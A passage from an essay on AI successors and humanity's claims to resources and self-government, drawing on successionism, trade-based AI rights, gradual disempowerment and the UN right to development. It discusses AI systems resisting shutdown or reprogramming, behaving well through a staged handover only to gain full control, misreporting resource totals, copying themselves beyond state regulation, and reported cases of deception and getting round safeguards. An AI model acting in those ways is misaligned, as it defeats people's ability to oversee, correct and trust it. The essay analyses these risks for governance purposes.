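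Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, adds the moral condition that AI be a "worthy successor". In *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, he presents his interview series as a search for posthuman minds that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports on an invitation-only symposium he organised on the idea. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing.

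The main weakness in Faggella's position is the inference that a worthier mind should control everything. A mind wiser and happier than any human might deserve more resources or influence than humans, but not necessarily all of them. Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, it would give up 0.01 percent of resources to leave room for humanity. They also note that many moral theories forbid taking other people's possessions, even to give them to somebody who would benefit more. In practice, people could also mistake an unworthy successor for a worthy one and be unable to reverse the choice.

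A commenter on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that it is too early to reject every form of succession, because any account of what makes a life valuable has to allow that some non-human life might have more of that value. This is a fair point about what could be best in the long run, but it does not show that a successor may replace people who object.

Faggella has also interviewed people with less drastic ideas. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a successor that is a whole civilization, improved by AI. Forethought has separately argued for handing decisions to AI systems, on the grounds that they will make much better ones on many important subjects. It prefers systems that revise their values through careful reflection, because locking in values close to present human ones would probably miss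 almost everything worth having. But people would still have an interest in making their own decisions, even if AI systems made better ones. For example, humans could let AI systems plan the use of distant galaxies and still insist on running their own schools.

### Security through trade

A good moral claim will not protect humanity if the successors ignore it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) therefore look for an arrangement that both sides would keep out of self-interest. They would give AI systems the rights corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

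Under present law, AI systems are property. If a capable system has the wrong goals, its owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it, which gives the system a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better at peace than if both attacked. In their example, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 points and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

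Each contract gives both sides a small gain, and they can keep making more. For instance, humans might provide computing power in return for a cancer cure. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, after 1,667 deals each has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would in general only increase the number of deals required, but with a high enough discount, no number of deals is enough. With their numbers, if each deal counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, the total gain from trade can never pass 3,000 and attacking stays more profitable. Trade is more profitable only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per deal. Two large economies making thousands of deals a day could easily meet that condition, but a small human population with little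 to sell might not.

Peace would still depend on trust. Each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. But this research concerns human societies, whose members can all do roughly the same kinds of work.

Humans would also need to keep something worth selling. Salib and Goldstein point to comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI system that was short of computer chips might likewise hire humans to maintain its servers, because people do not need those chips to live. But if it was short of energy, it would have an incentive to take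 all the power and "let humans starve in the dark", because feeding the workers would use up energy it needed.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that a superintelligence will eventually be limited only by matter and the laws of physics. Humans would then compete with it for the matter it most wanted, and they would have nothing to offer that it could not make from the same matter.

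Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't guarantee humanity a reserve or a share. People would keep their property and could become immensely rich, but nobody would have a duty to improve their condition. Salib and Goldstein note that governments often protect the contracts of foreign companies, which have no political rights, because they profit from the companies' business. Humanity could be safe on similar terms and still have no say in how the world developed.

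Their proposal relies heavily on the language of rights, but the new rights belong to AI systems. They would not give those systems a right to improve themselves or reproduce, because a sudden increase in AI power could destroy the incentive to trade. Human security would thus depend on limits to AI growth that humans might be unable to enforce once AI systems held most of the power.

### Losing influence without a takeover

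Humans could also lose their bargaining power without any attack or broken contract. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. A company that mistreats everybody runs short of staff and customers, and a government needs people to work and pay taxes. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output.

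If AI systems did most of the work, companies and states would depend less on people. A company that kept human managers might lose to one that did not, even if both owners preferred to keep people in charge. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens representation. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist.

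Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment". If people's income grows by 2 percent a year while the economy grows by 10 percent, after 50 years people are about 2.7 times richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 percent to about 2.3 percent. They regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse, because people can no longer direct resources towards ends they have chosen.

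In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to buy necessities. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says humans would probably not survive long once AI systems controlled an ever-growing share of real resources. If that is right, even a comfortable decline would lead to extinction, and a rule that only slowed the decline would not be enough.

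Both forecasts could fail if people reacted early. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios combine steady human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment might instead lead to strikes, new laws or unrest that slowed the technology. Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but they think competition would tend to defeat it, since those who refused to replace humans would lose ground to those who did replace them.

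"Gradual Disempowerment" aims for people to keep enough influence to pursue their own ends, which is closest to an open-ended claim. The paper discusses human preferences and influence instead of rights, and does not propose a percentage. It suggests measuring how much influence people have lost and protecting what remains, but says that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the loss.

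## Applying the right to a settlement with AI successors

Most proposals for dividing resources between humans and AI successors are about how much humanity should get. The right to development also concerns who decides, which can change how a settlement looks. An example with invented numbers shows how.

### Three settlements over three centuries

Suppose that total resources start at 10,000 units, that humanity starts with 1 of them, and that the total grows tenfold each century. That is about 2.3 percent a year, somewhat slower than the world economy has grown in recent decades. At 10 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take a little over 70 years instead of 300.

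Under a fixed reserve, humanity keeps its 1 unit forever and governs itself. Under a fixed share, it always gets 0.01 percent of the total. Under the remaining settlement, which we can call managed welfare, AI systems own everything. They spend as much on people as the fixed share would provide, but they plan the spending themselves.

| | Start | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
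|---|---|---|---|---|
| All resources | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Fixed reserve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reserve as a percentage of the total | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| Fixed share | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spending on people under managed welfare | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Managed welfare and the fixed share cost the successors the same amount, so any difference between them must come from who is in control.

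Population growth also matters. If the number of people doubles every century, after 300 years each person on the reserve has an eighth of the resources that each person had at the start, while each person under the fixed share has 125 times the starting amount. But if the population grew tenfold every century, even the fixed share would give each person no more than at the start.

In the Endorois case, the African Commission held that a state violates the right to development if it fails on either process or outcome. Managed welfare fails on process, however much the successors spend, because people enjoy development but take no part in it. Under Article 3(f) of the draft covenant that Akram presented, individuals and peoples determine the priorities of development. If residents wanted an observatory and the AI planners built a concert hall instead, the residents would have lost a choice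 that belonged to them, even if they loved the concerts.

Taking part could still matter even if the planners tried to predict exactly what people would have chosen and build that. People often work out what they want by arguing about it, so there may be no settled wish to predict until they have argued. They would also have to trust the planners to report the prediction honestly.

People could make managed welfare acceptable by hiring the planners and keeping the power to dismiss them, as a town does with an engineer. But they would have to be able to use that power in practice. After a century of excellent service, perhaps no human would know how to run the water supply, so nobody would dare to dismiss the planners.

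Whether the fixed share satisfies the right depends on who decides how to spend the 1,000 units. An elected human assembly would do much better on process than a small committee the successors had picked. Somebody also has to measure the total. If the successors reported 5 million units instead of 10 million, humanity would get 500 units instead of 1,000. People who controlled only a ten-thousandth of everything would struggle to check that report. The share also gives humans no say over the other 99.99 percent, even if the successors use it to build solar collectors that dim the sunlight reaching Earth.

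The fixed reserve may pass. Its process is sound if people understood the boundary, could have refused it and now govern themselves. Its outcome can be sound too, because knowledge can raise welfare without more resources. If people learned to get twice as much use out of each unit every century, they would be eight times better supplied after 300 years, though each person would be no better supplied if the population had also doubled every century. The draft covenant's preamble supports a broad view of improvement, since it describes development as widening people's choices to achieve a more satisfactory "intellectual, emotional, moral and spiritual existence". Zhang reports that Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, likewise told the anniversary meeting in September 2026 that development "is not merely about economic growth". But improvement from knowledge alone might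 continue for ever without exceeding a certain level.

Awkwardly, the reserve can pass the test with 1 unit even though managed welfare fails it with 1,000. A parent whose child needed an expensive treatment might reasonably prefer managed welfare. The test does not show she is wrong, because it identifies violations of one right and does not measure how good people's lives are. Managed welfare would no longer fail on process if she and everyone else had freely chosen it and could leave it.

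### Who would hold the right, and to what

The draft covenant gives the right to development to individuals and peoples, and it is uncertain whether humanity counts as a people. The preamble calls the realization of the right "a common concern of humankind". This gives everyone a reason to care about the right, but doesn't make humanity its holder.

Governments still disagree about whether groups can hold the right to development. At a meeting of the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development in April 2026, the EU's delegate put the individual at the centre as the rights holder, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *1st Meeting, 13th Session of the Expert Mechanism* (2026). Uganda, speaking for the 121 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, repeated that the right belongs to every human person and all peoples. The EU's position would leave humans living under AI successors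 with about 8 billion separate claims. Each person could still object to being excluded from decisions, but no single person could demand a larger territory for humanity.

The content of the right to development transfers to a settlement with AI successors better than its holder does. Claims to participate and to choose priorities make as much sense against an AI system as against a government, and the example shows that they can distinguish between two settlements with identical budgets. The draft covenant is much less useful for claiming resources. Article 5(3) lets peoples freely dispose of their own wealth and forbids anyone to deprive them of their means of subsistence. This would protect humanity's 1 unit but would not add to it.

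### Why would AI successors owe humanity anything?

The right to development grew out of colonial injustice and the belief that peoples are equals. The draft covenant's preamble still lists colonization, neo-colonization and foreign domination among the obstacles to the right. If AI successors had conquered the Earth, humanity could argue from a similar history. If they had gained their wealth peacefully, they could deny that they had any injustice to remedy, and humanity would need another basis for its claim.

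Humans' creation of AI seems a weak basis for all of humanity to claim a share. The engineers who built it are a tiny fraction of humanity, and a fisherman in Senegal had no part in their work. The connection would also grow more distant over time, since the creators' descendants might be making claims against successors built by earlier AI systems. Creating something can also give the creator duties to it. Parents owe their children care partly because the children did not ask to exist, and people who built AI systems for profit might similarly owe those systems something, if the systems have interests.

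Far more people supplied the data and labour. Companies train AI systems on text, pictures and computer code that millions of people produced, and they pay workers to label data and rate answers. The *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study*, by the advocacy group IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, warns that AI's current course could capture the systems through which people produce and share knowledge, and perpetuate a "neo-colonial development project". On this view, the use of people's data would be more a new instance of the colonial ground than a replacement for it.

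The data argument also fits the Endorois decision, which entitled the community to share in the benefits from the use of its land. If the successors' wealth came from human knowledge, humanity could ask for a share of it on similar reasoning. However, speakers of a language with hardly any written text supplied very little data, and people not yet born have supplied none. The argument therefore supports a claim by contributors better than a claim by humanity as a whole.

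How much the contributors could claim depends on whether they resemble suppliers or investors. A supplier who sells bricks for a factory is paid for the bricks, while an investor who provides 0.01 percent of the money owns 0.01 percent of the factory, however large it becomes. Suppose that half of the original 10,000 units came from human data and that the successors owed people 0.02 percent of that half, which is 1 unit. If all later growth came from the successors' own discoveries, the payment would still be 1 unit after 300 years. Treating humans as suppliers would lead to a fixed reserve, while treating them as investors would lead to a fixed share. Companies have generally treated people's data as something to collect or buy, so humanity would have to argue that it should have been treated as an investor from the start.

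The successors' duty could instead rest on their ability to help. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that ties an actor's duties under international law to its capabilities. Its example is the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty under which all states share responsibility but more capable states are expected to do more. By this reasoning, successors with 99.99 percent of all resources would owe the most, whether or not they had harmed anyone. But the Protocol divides up a duty that states had already accepted. The successors could agree that capable parties should do more of any common task and still deny that humanity's development is a common task.

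The remaining possible grounds are dignity and equality, which do not depend on anything people have done or suffered. According to the preamble, the right "derives from the inherent dignity of all members of the human family", so a newborn has it as fully as an engineer does. States are also equal regardless of their power. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Dignity and equality are the best grounds for a claim on everyone's behalf, but they are better at explaining why people matter than who must provide for them. Combining them with the argument from capability would cover both points, but it would persuade only successors that already accepted human dignity.

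### Can the draft covenant bind an AI system?

AI systems are not states and could not join the draft covenant. Three of its articles might still reach them.

The term "legal person" in Article 2 would cover AI systems only if domestic or international law gave them legal personality. They are still property, so they do not qualify. If a country let them own property, make contracts and sue, as Salib and Goldstein propose, they would probably qualify, so the reform that gave them rights would also subject them to the covenant's duties.

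As a legal person, an AI system would have the general duty in Article 7 not to take part in violating the right. It might breach this duty by confining people to a territory without consulting them. It would not breach it just by becoming wealthy nearby, because the duty is only to refrain from violations. An AI system would not have agreed to the article, but that alone would not exempt it. Laws against theft also bind people who never agreed to them, although a thief, unlike the AI system, lives under a government that can arrest him.

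Article 11 instead makes states responsible for "agents" they are in a position to regulate. AI researchers use "agent" for a system that acts with some independence, though nothing suggests the drafters meant this. A data centre is on some state's territory, so a government that could inspect or switch off a system there would have a duty to act if the system threatened people's development.

But the duty covers only agents that a state can still regulate. Suppose the system had copied itself to computers in 40 countries and was running the government's own power grid. The government might no longer be able to regulate it, and the duty would lapse just when people most needed protection.

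Article 11 is therefore more useful before AI systems become that powerful. It requires "all necessary, appropriate and reasonable measures", and one could argue that keeping the ability to regulate is such a measure. On that reading, a state that gave up this ability could hardly use its inability to regulate as an excuse. Article 21 adds some support, because it requires states to set up legal frameworks for assessing risks in advance, including risks from companies they can regulate. A plan to hand a country's ports or banks over to AI systems would clearly need such an assessment. However, neither article explicitly forbids a state from giving up control.

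### What present law asks of states

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, states should not put off preventive measures against serious and possibly irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They conclude that the principle, combined with states' existing duty under the right to life to protect people from some threats, obliges states to act before anyone can prove how dangerous AI is.

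Druzin and colleagues do not claim that extinction is likely. They accept that researchers disagree about the probability, and cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also acknowledge that lawyers still debate the content of the precautionary principle, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. A state could accept all the facts about the risk and still deny the duty if it rejected the principle as law or read it narrowly.

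Their argument would not help much against a comfortable reserve. They quote Bostrom's definition of existential risk in a footnote, and it covers more than extinction, but they base the states' duty on the right to life, and nobody on the reserve would have to die. A lawyer could try to extend the reasoning to the right to development and argue that states must also guard against an irreversible loss of humanity's ability to direct its own future. This would be harder to establish, because the right to life is in binding treaties throughout the world and the right to development is not. Precaution could also conflict with the right to development if strict rules kept useful AI from poorer countries.

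Druzin and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights do not directly address extinction. The EU law requires a way to switch certain systems off safely, but they consider the requirement's practical effectiveness debatable.

The UN human rights office published a report on states' duties in June 2026. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* explains that these duties apply when anyone designs, develops, buys, sells, deploys or operates AI. The summary in the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) lists repeated impact assessments, public participation in AI governance and a right to contest AI-assisted decisions. States should also refrain from high-risk uses, such as in policing or welfare administration, if they cannot effectively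 reduce the risks. The report covers cumulative harm from several AI agents, which is relevant to a gradual loss of human influence that no single system causes.

The UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development planned a study of AI, regulation and that right for its 2024–2026 cycle, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Call for input for EMRTD study* (2025). By the time of the call, the study's title had changed to cover cultural rights. Klentiana Mahmutaj, who chaired the Mechanism, wrote the draft, which experts discussed in New York on 22 April 2026, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI, Cultural Rights* (2026). The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a discussion of the study for 14 September.

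The concerns around the study were mainly about culture and inequality. UN Geneva (2025) summarises a discussion that October in which speakers covered AI's effects on art, its risks to creativity, its use in preserving culture, and how their countries were regulating and promoting it. In *Ensuring Development for All*, Farge and Bochnakian report concern that AI could deepen cultural and economic asymmetries unless human rights principles govern it. South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) describes both potential for progress and new risks, particularly for developing countries.

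Kriebitz and colleagues (December 2025) go somewhat further. They describe generative and "agentic" AI as transforming how people produce and experience culture, and they examine the assumptions about development that designers build into algorithms. An AI tutor, for example, might teach children everywhere that a good life means a salaried job in a city. This matters for self-direction because people could have every formal power to choose their future while AI systems shaped what they wanted. But Kriebitz and colleagues are still concerned with a technology's influence on people, and they look for the remedy in how people govern it.

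A statement by Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, comes closest to treating AI as more than a tool. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he warned on 14 September 2026 that advanced systems had got round safeguards, used deception and pursued objectives in ways their developers did not anticipate. He saw a danger of irreversible change for "generations of humanity to come". Yet he directed his demands at the companies building the systems, which are based mainly in China and the United States, and called for urgent governance of AI.

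All this work treats AI as a technology that people make and use, even when it behaves in ways they did not intend, and assigns the duties to states and companies. That is sensible while people can still control AI systems, but this work barely addresses what the systems themselves might owe humanity.

### What could people do about a breach?

AI successors would probably have even less to fear from a court than Kenya, which has largely ignored the Ogiek judgments. Any effective remedy would therefore have to come before the successors became too strong to compel.

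People could, for example, hand over control in ten stages, moving to the next only if AI systems had kept their promises in the previous one. The systems would have a reason to behave well for the first nine stages but much less reason after the tenth, because people would have nothing left to withhold. A system that planned ahead might behave well throughout just to reach that point. Stopping at the ninth stage would preserve some leverage, provided that people still controlled something the systems needed and could not replace.

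### Could AI systems claim the same right?

Nobody knows whether any AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. If AI systems do, they might claim the right to development as peoples, and the features that the African Commission associates with a people would not clearly exclude them. For example, a million copies of one AI model might share a history, a language and something like an ideology more completely than any nation does.

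The 1986 declaration gives the right to "every human person", whereas Article 4 of the draft covenant gives it to "every individual", which would slightly help the case for including AI successors. The drafters were very probably not thinking of AI, and the preamble's reference to the human family counts against reading "individual" to include it. But a legal definition cannot settle the moral question, because if an AI system could suffer or have its plans ruined, the treaty's restriction to humans would be a poor reason to dismiss its interests.

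Humanity's claim would survive even if AI systems also held the right, just as India's right to development does not cancel Bhutan's. In the example, the fixed share leaves AI systems with 9,999,000 of the 10 million units after 300 years, so their development could continue almost uninterrupted. Article 7 also prevents anyone from using the covenant to justify destroying or impairing another's rights under it. That would protect humans from AI systems that cited their own development as a reason to take the reserve, and would likewise protect AI systems from humans.

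The conflict would become more serious if total resources stopped growing, because more for one side would then mean less for the other. AI systems could also copy themselves and form new peoples within hours, so a rule that gave every people an equal amount would soon leave humans with almost nothing. The right to development contains no such rule because it does not assign quantities, which is usually a weakness but would be useful here.

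The objection has a more immediate consequence for humans, who are the stronger party today. People decide what AI systems are for, how to train them and when to switch them off, without the systems' consent. If some of those systems have moral status, consistency would require people to give them some of what humanity hopes to receive later. People who refused would have a poor case for demanding the same treatment once AI systems were strong. It would be enough to grant AI systems a right to develop as long as they do not impair the same right in others. People would not have to let them expand without limit, which could bring about the succession that people fear.

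### If rich states resisted it, why would stronger minds comply?

Forty years of experience support this objection. Bafana reports that leaders warned the right "has promised more than it has delivered", and according to the draft covenant's own preamble, nobody has yet put the right into effective operation. Extreme poverty has fallen, and nearly half the world now has some form of social protection, according to allAfrica (2026). But it is hard to know whether the declaration contributed much to either, since countries would have wanted growth and pensions without it.

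Unlike rich states, AI successors might not have to answer to voters who would rather spend aid money at home. People would have had some influence over the successors' values, because people trained at least the first of them. Compliance could also take only a small share of their resources. The main donor countries' aid, as a share of national income, is more than 30 times the 0.01 percent in the example, though the comparison is rough because income differs from total resources. Many of those governments reject the legal claim and pay anyway, which suggests that a small contribution does not require acceptance of the right.

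None of this shows that the successors would comply. Rich states need trade, allies and a good reputation, and they have still resisted the right's more expensive demands. An argument alone would be a weak defence against successors that needed nothing from humans. The right would have more influence on people. It could help negotiators recognise that a generous offer of managed welfare was missing something, or persuade a government not to hand over powers it could never get back.

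### Is the claim only a preference for our own species?

A critic might accept that humans deserve good lives but still ask why humanity should have its own share of the universe. If AI minds could use the same resources better, reserving some for humans because they are human might be speciesism, a mere preference for one's own species.

If Neanderthals had survived on a large island and humans held all the power everywhere else, most people would probably think that the Neanderthals should have a say in their own future, and that feeding them well would not justify running their lives. If so, the principle protects any group of beings who can form plans and govern themselves. Humans would benefit from it without being special, just as Iceland's right to govern itself does not depend on Icelanders being better than other people.

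This reply works well for self-government but less well for dividing resources. Suppose there were 8 billion humans and 800 trillion AI minds whose interests mattered equally. An equal division would give humans 0.001 percent of all resources, so a share of 0.01 percent would give each human ten times as much as each AI mind. Anyone who defended the larger share would need a reason other than species. Human bodies might need more energy than computer chips to support an equally good life, or people might have a prior claim to resources they were already using. The first reason would justify extra resources only until people's needs were met, and the second would support a claim to the Earth much better than a claim to a distant galaxy.
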